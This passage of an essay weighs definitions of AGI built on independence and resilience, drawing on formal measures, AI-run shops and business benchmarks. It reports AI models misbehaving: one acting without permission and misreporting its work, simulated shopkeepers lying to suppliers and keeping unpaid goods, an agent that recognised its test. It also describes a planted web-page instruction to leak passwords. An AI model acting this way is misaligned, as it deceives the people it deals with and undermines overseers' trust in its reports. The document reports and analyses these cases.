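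Legg and Hutter turned the idea into mathematics. They score an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, which they call its "universal intelligence," as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal.
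- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only two environments, one taking 3 bits to describe and the other 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the complex one and nothing in the simple one would score about 0.001. A beginner that earned half the reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.06, or 64 times as much. Deep Blue likewise scores very low, because chess, at which it excels, is complex and therefore has little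 weight, and it fails at almost everything else.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same numbers and predicts 58. The measure captures what is hard about an open environment in that the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in and has to find out by acting.

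Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives a continuous score with no threshold for AGI. The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent. No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know what a person would score, but suggest it might not be very high compared with some learning programs.

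Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that the scores depend on which abstract computer one uses to measure complexity, and that the right choice can make any agent look optimal. Legg and Hutter had answered the general worry by pointing out that changing the computer shifts complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits. This is true, but that number can be large compared with the complexity of the simplest environments, which receive most of the weight in the score. The formula also treats the agent as a fixed rule outside its environment, so a flood can reduce the agent's reward but can't damage its circuits. The formula therefore leaves out much of resilience.

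The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources." Such a system has finite memory and computing power, new tasks can arrive at any moment and need timely answers, and its experience may contain anything. AIXI would not qualify because it needs unlimited computing power. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, draws provisional conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives. Bennett prefers this approach and argues that a system able to adapt with limited resources can also meet goals in a wide range of environments.

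Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, tries to state the "minimal consensus" among AGI researchers and regards the resulting definition as almost equivalent to Wang's. Xu starts from two axioms, that an intelligent system can learn and that its computing resources are limited, and defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to the open environment with limited resources and "satisfies certain principles." Adapting means that the system's performance tends to improve while its surroundings are fairly stable, and that its internal state changes in certain directions. An environment is open if its problems have no predefined boundary and if regularities the system has relied on may be overturned.

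Xu deliberately doesn't specify the principles, because researchers disagree about them. Some would include reasoning, planning or emotion, and others would include none. The definition doesn't require human-level ability, nor does it specify how much a system must improve or how hard its problems must be. Unless the principles add requirements, a program that got slightly better at easy tasks in changing surroundings would qualify.

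Xu's definition also sets a demanding standard for learning. Xu holds that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none afterwards, when they only apply what they have learned. On that reading, a language model whose network no longer changes would fail, while an agent that improves by keeping notes on its mistakes might pass. Xu calls the definition a consensus but reached it by reading and argument, without polling anyone, so it is safer to treat it as one proposal. It is still the closest of these definitions to a minimal threshold for AGI, though learning is not the same as resilience, since a system could cope with a power cut by using skills it already had.

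### Resilient idiots

Animals can thrive for a very long time without being clever. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Crosby and Shevlin, 2020) describes nematode worms and shellfish that stay fixed in one place as following a "Resilient Idiot" approach. Simple strategies are enough for these animals because their goals are simple and their surroundings are stable.

Crosby and Shevlin think that Wang's definition handles the worm correctly, since it requires more than getting by in easy conditions. But they object that it excludes two kinds of intelligent system. "Resilient Experts" have so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they rarely lack what they need. A bee, for example, navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarization of light and a record of its own speed and direction, so it can still find its way when the sky is overcast. "Fragile Geniuses" do something very difficult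 but cope badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably eat or get dressed. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses too, because few people could find food or build shelter without modern society.

Their remedy is to give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it does them. A definition of AGI based on independence and resilience needs the same addition, because otherwise a robotic shellfish would qualify. It should require the system to pursue goals that are hard to achieve in its setting, and to achieve them often. Breadth has to be a separate requirement, because an animal such as a bee can navigate superbly and still have a narrow range of abilities.

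The composer is a harder problem for such a definition. If someone can be brilliant without being resilient, a test of resilience doesn't measure intelligence as a whole. An AI that made great discoveries in mathematics but needed an engineer to rescue it every hour would fail the test. A supporter of the definition can accept that result only by treating AGI as a threshold for what a system can do unaided, not as a ranking of how clever it is.

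### What resilience involves

Resilience means that a system keeps functioning, and recovers, when it faces unfamiliar situations, disturbances, hostile people or its own mistakes. It helps to consider these separately, because a system may handle some well and others badly.

A situation is novel if it is unlike those the system was built for or has learned from. Deep water on a high-speed road appears to have been novel for Waymo's cars. Once engineers have changed the software to deal with flooded roads, another flood mainly tests that change, so testing how a system handles novelty requires a steady supply of new problems.

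In a disturbance, something familiar breaks or changes. When a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked human monitors to confirm how they should proceed. According to SFist, so many cars asked at once that the monitors couldn't keep up, and cars stalled in traffic. On an ordinary day, the monitors could handle the small amount of help each car needed. Disturbances often hit many machines at the same moment, so testing one machine at a time can miss how much the fleet depends on people.

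An uncontrolled environment can include hostile people, who, unlike bad weather, deliberately exploit a machine's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues include radio jamming, decoys and enemy fire among the things that make an environment difficult. A software agent may face a web page with hidden instructions to send its owner's passwords to a stranger. A good average record is little evidence that a system can withstand such attacks, because an attacker who finds one trick that works can keep using it. People fall for tricks too, so it would be unreasonable to require that an AI never be fooled.

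### Recovering from mistakes

A system can make mistakes even without bad luck or an adversary. To recover, it has to notice the error, prevent further harm and find a way back to its goal. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée made one mistake by driving into a construction zone and another by continuing. According to Slade's account in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the car sped up although there were signs, lights and police ahead. Police chased it before it eventually left the highway.

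Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the system makes an error on a fraction *p* of them and catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors. If any unrepaired error ruins the task and the steps are independent, the chance of success is (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With 99% success per step and no repairs, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%. If the system repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 has an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to about 90%.

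| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

A system that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Either improvement lets it take on tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. A system can therefore make mistakes quite often and still be dependable, as people often are.

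In real tasks, checking takes time, a repair can introduce a new error, and a system that misunderstood a step may misunderstand it again when checking its work. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in five is permanent, it will complete a 100-step task only about 82% of the time, even if it repairs every other error. To do better, it has to avoid the permanent errors, for instance by copying files before deleting them or stopping a car before it enters water.

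## The case for counting independent, resilient action as enough

Independence and resilience together suggest a fairly modest definition of AGI, one that does not require an AI to match people at most tasks. An AI would qualify if it could usually achieve several different kinds of demanding goals over a long period, in settings its makers had neither fully arranged nor listed in advance. It would have to do this without a person guiding, correcting or rescuing it, even when things went wrong.

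No author seems to have stated this exact definition, so it is a reconstruction from parts that several people have proposed. *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), an article from the Argentine news site Infobae, comes closest. It separates "functional AGI," which writes, programs and operates a computer while a person supervises, from "robust AGI," which people can leave alone like an employee with the keys to the office. Robust AGI understands, remembers, learns from experience and is, in theory, reliable beyond narrow assignments. The comparison conveys the idea well, but it leaves open how long the employee stays alone and what may go wrong in the meantime.

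### The adjustable parts

A usable version of the definition has to replace words like "several," "usually" and "long" with criteria testers can check. The settings below only illustrate how the parts work, and nobody has proposed these exact ones.

| Part | One possible setting | What a very easy setting would let in |
|---|---|---|
| Time without help | A month | A program that finishes one short job |
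| Surroundings | Ordinary offices, shops, streets or the open internet | A robot that works only in a tidy laboratory |
| Success rate | 80% of attempts, for each kind of goal separately | A system that got lucky once |
| Disturbances | A broken tool, a changed rule, an attempted fraud and a mistake of its own, all without warning | A system that copes only with good days |
| Breadth | Three out of ten unlike kinds of goal, which testers choose after the makers have finished | A robot taxi |

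The settings affect one another because the chance of failure grows with time. A system with an 80% chance of lasting a month has only about a 7% chance of lasting a year, if the months are independent. Testing would also be slow. To be 95% confident that the true monthly rate is above 80%, testers would need to see 14 month-long successes in a row, because a system with a rate of exactly 80% would manage that only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). They could save time by running copies of an AI side by side, which they can't do with a person.

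*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) provides the nearest published numbers, scoring agents from 0 to 1 on ten qualities. To reach the "Self-Improving AI" level, an agent must keep at least 80% of its baseline score for seven days, without human repairs, while testers change interfaces and update software. The next level, "Baby AGI," requires 0.75 for autonomy but only 0.5 for generality, and full AGI requires 0.9 for both. Generality depends on the share of task families in which the agent's average work is good enough.

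Baby AGI is therefore an independent system of moderate breadth, much like the one in the reconstruction. But Chojecki also requires it to improve itself and to benefit from working in a team. The autonomy score is flawed because it counts the actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap, so an agent that repeated the same actions without making progress could score well. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic data, so the numbers are only sensible starting points.

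### The nearest proposals

The self-controlling program in Pennachin and Goertzel's definition has breadth and independence. The definition doesn't mention coping with trouble, and it includes an inner life, which the reconstruction leaves out. Goertzel came closer to resilience in 2014, when he wrote that a generally intelligent system should handle situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators" (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). He didn't say there that the system must do so without help.

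Wozniak's coffee test takes place somewhere nobody has prepared, but it covers one kind of goal, lasts a few minutes and needs a robot body. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a broader set of five tasks: understanding a movie, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these may show a system isn't AGI, but doubt that passing them all would show that it is. Marcus also wants resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's, which is a higher standard than the reconstruction sets.

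In Mustafa Suleyman's test, an AI has to work for months in a real market to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted it to replace the Turing test, which he thinks doesn't show whether a machine can plan ahead. The AI would have to research a business opportunity, generate blueprints for a product and find a manufacturer, according to a description quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. Suleyman has since specified that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

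Suleyman calls a system that passes his test "artificial capable intelligence," meaning a program that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention, and regards it as a milestone on the way to AGI. This is nearly the same threshold as the reconstruction's, under a different name. His test of it is too hard in one way, since few adults could multiply their money tenfold in several months, and too easy in another, since a program could pass one time in ten by staking everything on a single fair bet at nine to one.

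In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He notes that a system can have some of these without the others. It may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. His full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and he concedes in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that no human has that kind of intelligence. The same chapter lists weaker grades of AGI, but it describes the first by average human performance and gives the next only "significant but limited autonomy," so a thoroughly independent system of moderate ability has no obvious place on the list.

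Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company Every, wrote in Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* in July 2025 that we will have AGI when "it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously." He compares AI to an infant that gradually learns to tolerate longer separations from its caregivers. An agent worth running continuously would have to learn from experience, manage its memory, find and pursue new goals, contact its user when necessary, and be reliable enough that people didn't fear expensive mistakes. He deliberately sets no exact criteria for these requirements.

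Shipper's threshold depends on prices, though he calls it binary, irreversible and immovable. If computing became much cheaper, a mediocre agent might be worth leaving on, and if electricity became much more expensive, a good one might not be. An agent can also run all day while needing its owner's help throughout. In his later essay *After Automation*, Shipper reports that his company of almost 30 people has automated everything it can and seems to have more human work than ever. In its essay *2026*, the investment firm Sequoia, which already counts long-running agents as AGI, expects people to run several at once and become their managers, so the agents may still be getting plenty of help.

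Level 4 of *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) requires more initiative than the reconstruction does. A system must produce "spontaneous, unprompted outputs" that come from its internal state, and there is a separate test for idle periods. This initiative seems unnecessary for independence, since a night guard who acts only when an alarm sounds can still do the whole job without help.

### The argument

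The argument for treating resilient independence as AGI has three premises.

1. The term "AGI" should mark the point at which AI stops being a tool that needs a person at hand.
2. An AI with resilient independence has reached that point.
3. An AI can have resilient independence without matching people at most tasks.

If all of these are true, AGI could exist while AI was still worse than people at most things.

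The point at which AI no longer needs a person at hand is worth marking because human attention limits how much a tool can do. If an agent needs six minutes of someone's time for every hour it works, one person can keep ten agents going. If it needs 36 seconds, one person can keep 100 going. If it needs none, the limit is the supply of chips and power. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* similarly contrasts a tool that makes people more productive with an independent agent that is more like an addition to the labor force. Because each cut in the attention an agent needs lets one person run more of them, much of the change could come gradually, before that need reaches zero.

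### Tools that need people

An AI tool that depends on people may still transform the world. Todd allows that AI might be amazing at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs. Aguirre argues that controllable tools could revolutionize medicine and speed up science without anyone building AGI. If the biggest changes might come from tools, it is fair to ask why the field's most famous term should be reserved for systems that act independently.

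The best reply is that AGI doesn't have to be the name for every important kind of AI. "Transformative AI" already names systems with enormous effects, and electricity had such effects while always depending on people. Resilient independence changes the kind of control people have. Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that the AI systems of the time mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something." People can stop a tool like that by ignoring it, but an agent that can deal with its own problems will carry on until someone actively stops it.

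A critic can also object that this defines autonomous AI, and that the "general" in AGI means something else. *Levels of AGI* likewise separates autonomy from generality, a choice Aguilera Briones praises for being explicit. A supporter can reply that uncontrolled surroundings keep producing unforeseen problems, which Goertzel thought a general system should handle. That is a good reason to treat resilience as evidence of generality, but it won't persuade someone who uses "AGI" to mean breadth. No experiment could either, because the disagreement is about how to use a word.

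Morris and colleagues make a more practical objection to definitions that depend on deployment. A supervised trial in a real shop would avoid most of the difficulty, provided the supervisors only watched. But the longer and more varied the trial, the more it would resemble deployment.

### Malware and the need for breadth

Computer worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. They can persist without help in hostile, uncontrolled settings, spreading through networks their creators never saw while security companies try to wipe them out, but nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. A reader of Shipper's essay raised a milder version of this objection, pointing out that servers and fridges are always on too.

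Most computer worms don't recover from failures. A copy that reaches a well-protected computer fails, and the worm survives because other copies find unprotected ones. A more sophisticated worm might rewrite itself whenever something blocked it, but it would still have only one kind of goal, so the definition also needs to require a minimum range of goals.

That minimum is hard to set. If the makers know the goals in advance, they can bundle together a separate program for each, so testers should choose the goals after the system is built. Suppose they draw ten kinds of goal at random from everything people do for a living and require success at all ten. A system that could do half of all the kinds would pass about one time in 1,000, and one that could do 90% of them would pass only 35% of the time, so this would in effect be a test of human-level generality.

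Requiring three of the ten keeps the threshold low. A system that could do half of all kinds of work would pass about 95% of the time, and one that could do a twentieth would pass about 1% of the time. The threshold is also lower than the fourth of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality, which Lassiter and Bent summarize as requiring success in most human cognitive domains.

The exact number in the minimal definition matters a great deal, but it is arbitrary. Todd acknowledges that any point at which AI becomes "general enough" is ultimately arbitrary, including in other definitions. He prefers the human level because it is a natural place to draw the line. Supporters of the minimal definition have no equally natural number to offer.

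An AI might also need a person at hand because it can't be trusted, even if it is competent. Infobae reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, because in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Someone had to watch the model to restrain it. Shipper's definition would exclude an agent like this if its users didn't trust it enough to leave it running. The reconstruction counts only the help a system needs to succeed, so an untrustworthy agent could qualify. That seems right for a definition of ability, because dishonesty doesn't make an agent less capable. People also have more reason to worry about an untrustworthy agent if it can manage without them.

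### A world built by people

People built offices, shops and streets for other people, so acting independently in them may take nearly every ability people have. Someone running a café for a month might have to read a smudged invoice, calm an angry customer, notice that a supplier is lying, remember a promise from three weeks earlier and work out why the freezer is making a noise. An AI that lacked any one of these abilities might eventually need a person to step in. If so, the minimal definition would require the same abilities as the full one.

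Rare weaknesses can ruin a long job even if they hardly affect an average score. An agent that handles 95% of unexpected problems has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 of them. It would have to handle about 99% to raise that chance above 80%.

Todd similarly expects AI with abilities narrower than people's to remain a tool, and associates independent agency with AI that can do almost everything a person can. *Real AGI*, an essay on a discussion forum, suggests that the abilities might arrive together because they strengthen one another. A system that learns can keep the results of its slow reasoning and use them to reason faster next time, and it almost has to pursue goals on its own to gather useful new information.

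The best reply is that a system can often work around a weakness. A café owner who is bad at arithmetic uses a cash register. An AI that couldn't tell when a supplier was lying could refuse to pay before delivery, and one that was bad on the telephone could send emails. AI systems also have strengths that people lack, such as recording every conversation and searching the records in seconds. They may not need the same abilities as a person to reach the same goal.

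The goals matter as well as the surroundings. Foxes live in cities with very few human abilities because they need only food, shelter and a mate. The definition requires harder goals than these, but how much harder is one of its adjustable parts. An agent could handle a month of ordinary problems at three kinds of work while falling well short of human-level generality, but to withstand ten years of skilled sabotage at any kind of work, it would need to come close to that level. The third premise is therefore plausible when the requirements are modest and probably false when they are extreme. Trials in which agents run real shops test it more directly than argument does.

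Even if resilient independence did require most human abilities, an AI might match people on most tests and still be unable to cope alone. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*, by a chief executive who also researches AGI, ranks acting in the world as a higher threshold than reasoning. It judges that AI has met the standard for reasoning but has a long way to go in acting, because it is far behind people in complex and unfamiliar settings. This is one person's assessment, but AI could meet the minimal definition later than one based on tests of reasoning, even though the minimal definition is meant to require fewer abilities.

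### A taxi, an adult and a proof

A robot taxi does well on independence and surroundings but fails on breadth. Taking a tourist to a museum, taking a nurse to a hospital and delivering a parcel are all the same kind of goal. It would probably fail on disturbances too, since Waymo's cars have needed human help during floods, roadworks and a power cut. The taxi fits Aguirre's description of systems that are "autonomous but limited in scope."

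An ordinary adult ought to pass a minimal test of general intelligence, so a threshold that most adults would fail is too strict. Given ten random jobs and some time to learn, a typical adult might manage as a cleaner, a shop assistant and a receptionist but not as a surgeon or a pilot. That person would pass if the test required three of the ten jobs, but not if it required all ten. The test also has to take place where people normally cope, which rules out places like glaciers, where most adults would need rescuing.

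Even independent adults call plumbers, ask for directions and go to the hospital. The definition should allow an AI to use services like these if it notices the need and arranges them itself. It must exclude help from a minder who watches for trouble and steps in, or from an expert who takes over the whole job. Some cases will be borderline, such as an agent that hires its own supervisor.

The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are a harder case. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages. A different model then spent 17 hours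 writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents did the mathematics themselves, but people steered the project. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave groups of agents different versions of the question, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. When almost 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Partway through, they replaced the model with a further-trained version, and they used the programming agent Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. The group that found the proof had this guidance, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* fairly describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

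They also relied heavily on techniques that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine. That shouldn't count against their independence, because human mathematicians build on earlier work too, but the prompts and shared ideas should, because they came during the work from people who were following its progress.

The agents worked in a far more controlled setting than a shop or a street. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored them. Nobody knew which mathematical approach would work, so the run is impressive evidence of coping with novelty. But in mathematics, unlike most work, one can check an answer without trying it out on the world. Agents can discard a wrong step and start again, having lost only time. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the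 one they meant to prove.

The run fails the minimal definition on breadth, because all its goals were mathematical. It also fails on surroundings and falls partly short on independence. It doesn't establish a success rate, because OpenAI moved its agents off the other Millennium problems before they had solved them. A competent café manager would pass the same definition without ever solving a Millennium problem. Anyone who finds that absurd probably wants "AGI" to mean great intellectual ability. For someone who wants it to mean an AI that people can leave alone, the run doesn't answer the main question, because nobody changed the equations halfway through or tried to trick the agents with a false theorem.

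## How AI agents have done outside controlled tests

Since 2025, AI agents have run several real shops, and these trials come closer than any exam to testing resilient independence. A shopkeeper has to find suppliers, set prices, keep track of money and deal with customers who may be trying to cheat. The agents have done many of these things competently, but they have needed human help with more than physical tasks.

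### Shops with an AI in charge

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, reordered goods and talked to customers over Slack, an office chat program. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused requests for harmful items. But it passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money overall.

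Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop with better tools and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It is hard to tell why, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the phase, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, however, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

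Andon Labs has since tried bigger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, and that the premises cost $7,500 a month. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, reports that about $60,000 was left after five months. By then the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and spent about the same amount on the AI alone.

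Those figures can't include all the shop's costs. The shop appears to have spent $60,000 (the missing $40,000 plus its revenue). Five months of rent and AI would account for $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock and wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately, so the real loss is probably larger.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that at first used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. By May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). By November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according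 to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world, much as in Mustafa Suleyman's test. The early results are poor. In early December 2026, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503.

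The losses alone are weak evidence, because many new shops run by people also lose money in their first year, and nobody ran these shops under a human manager for comparison. The agents' mistakes and the help they needed are more informative.

### Help from people

An agent was supposed to run the office shop with no human input, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In practice, people did a good deal of the work in all of these businesses.

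| Business | What people did |
|---|---|
| Office shop, phase one | Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach real suppliers |
| Office shop, phase two | People delivered and shelved the goods, checked purchases and got the agents out of bad deals |
| Andon Market | Clerks looked after the shop floor, and Andon Labs stepped in several times when the agent overlooked employment law |
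| Stockholm café | Baristas prepared and served everything, and engineers moved the agent to a newer OpenAI model |

The minimal definition lets an AI arrange ordinary services for itself, so relying on people to stack shelves needn't count against an agent, but needing them to rescue it does. In phase two, an engineer asked Claudius to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a muddled vote about a name, Claudius announced that a member of staff was now chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were not ready to run businesses by themselves, since none had made a meaningful profit even with regular intervention.

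A worker can correct an agent by quietly ignoring a bad instruction, which a count of formal interventions would probably leave out. One of Andon Market's clerks told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist." He sometimes ignored an instruction to check something in the back because that would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it.

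Accounts differ on who makes the decisions. An SFGate reporter who visited the store wrote that people had to rubber-stamp all of them. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertain strategy. A reporter on a short visit sees very little of the decision-making, and an agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence, so a complete log of decisions would be much better than either account.

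### Why the agents failed

An agent may fail because its model has poor judgment, or because its harness lacks something the model needs. Either failure counts against the current agent, but engineers can often fix a harness without waiting for a better model.

Many of the failures involved memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a business soon produces more text than that. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of rules it had written itself. Claudius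 announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Eagerness to please may explain this just as well as forgetting does.

Better tools fixed some of the early problems. In phase two, Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. But engineers added these safeguards after watching the agent fail, so the improvement is weak evidence that it could handle a new problem.

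Other limits came from what Anthropic allowed Claudius to do. The company gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything.

Poor judgment explains many of the agents' other mistakes. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving so much away. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence." They ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Luna has also set prices too high, charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

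Mona also failed to correct a mistake at the café. In the summer, it stopped ordering fresh food altogether because pastries were going to waste. In November, the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball, and lunchtime customers were walking out, according to the Vietnamese site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). A human manager might have made the same decision but would probably have reversed it within weeks.

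Claudius recovered from one strange episode, apparently by luck. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and recording an imaginary meeting in which security staff told it the whole thing was a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

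### A simulated year in business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year without human help. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

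GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, at about an eighth of Astra's running cost, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Progress has been fast, and Grok 4.3, three versions before Grok 4.7, had finished with $35.

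The best models can therefore stay on track through a simulated year without help, which is evidence of their independence. But the simulation is simpler than a real shop. It has no landlord or staff, sales depend on things like price, season and weather, and agents don't have to work out, for example, that people want a pastry with their coffee.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November. The model recalled the paper about the benchmark, including that each product had a set price elasticity (how much sales fall when the price rises). It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it was partly right, since the designers had planned such events. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.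 Its suspicions may explain some of its low score, but an agent that expects trouble from the start is not facing the surprises that a test of resilience requires.

The successful models sometimes cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. A real supplier could check its records, stop deliveries or sue, so some of these profits might not be possible outside the simulation. etailment reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson has also seen more ruthless models earn more in tests.

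### Open goals and agents that stay on

The AI Village tests agents on the open internet. Sage, the nonprofit that runs it, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a broad goal. In spring 2025 the first group raised about $2,000 for charity. The agents then had to write a story and share it with 100 people at a live event. Twenty-three people came to the event, which was held in a San Francisco park. A human volunteer helped run it, and visitors to the website could give the agents advice in the chat, so the agents weren't working entirely alone. They also wasted hours on a list of 93 contacts that one of them had invented. These models are now old, but the invented list shows that a group of agents can spread a mistake instead of catching it.

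Always-on personal agents, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, reached the public in 2026. They could provide much better evidence than a few shops because they handle many people's real accounts and errands. Neither company appears to have published how many jobs its agents finish without correction or how long they usually run before someone has to intervene. Both figures are needed to judge the agents' independence, which the number of users wouldn't show.

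Ramp, a corporate card provider, looked at whether companies' AI use continues when their employees go home, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If AI use were spread evenly through the week, about 14% of it would fall on Sunday. Sunday's actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is almost the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

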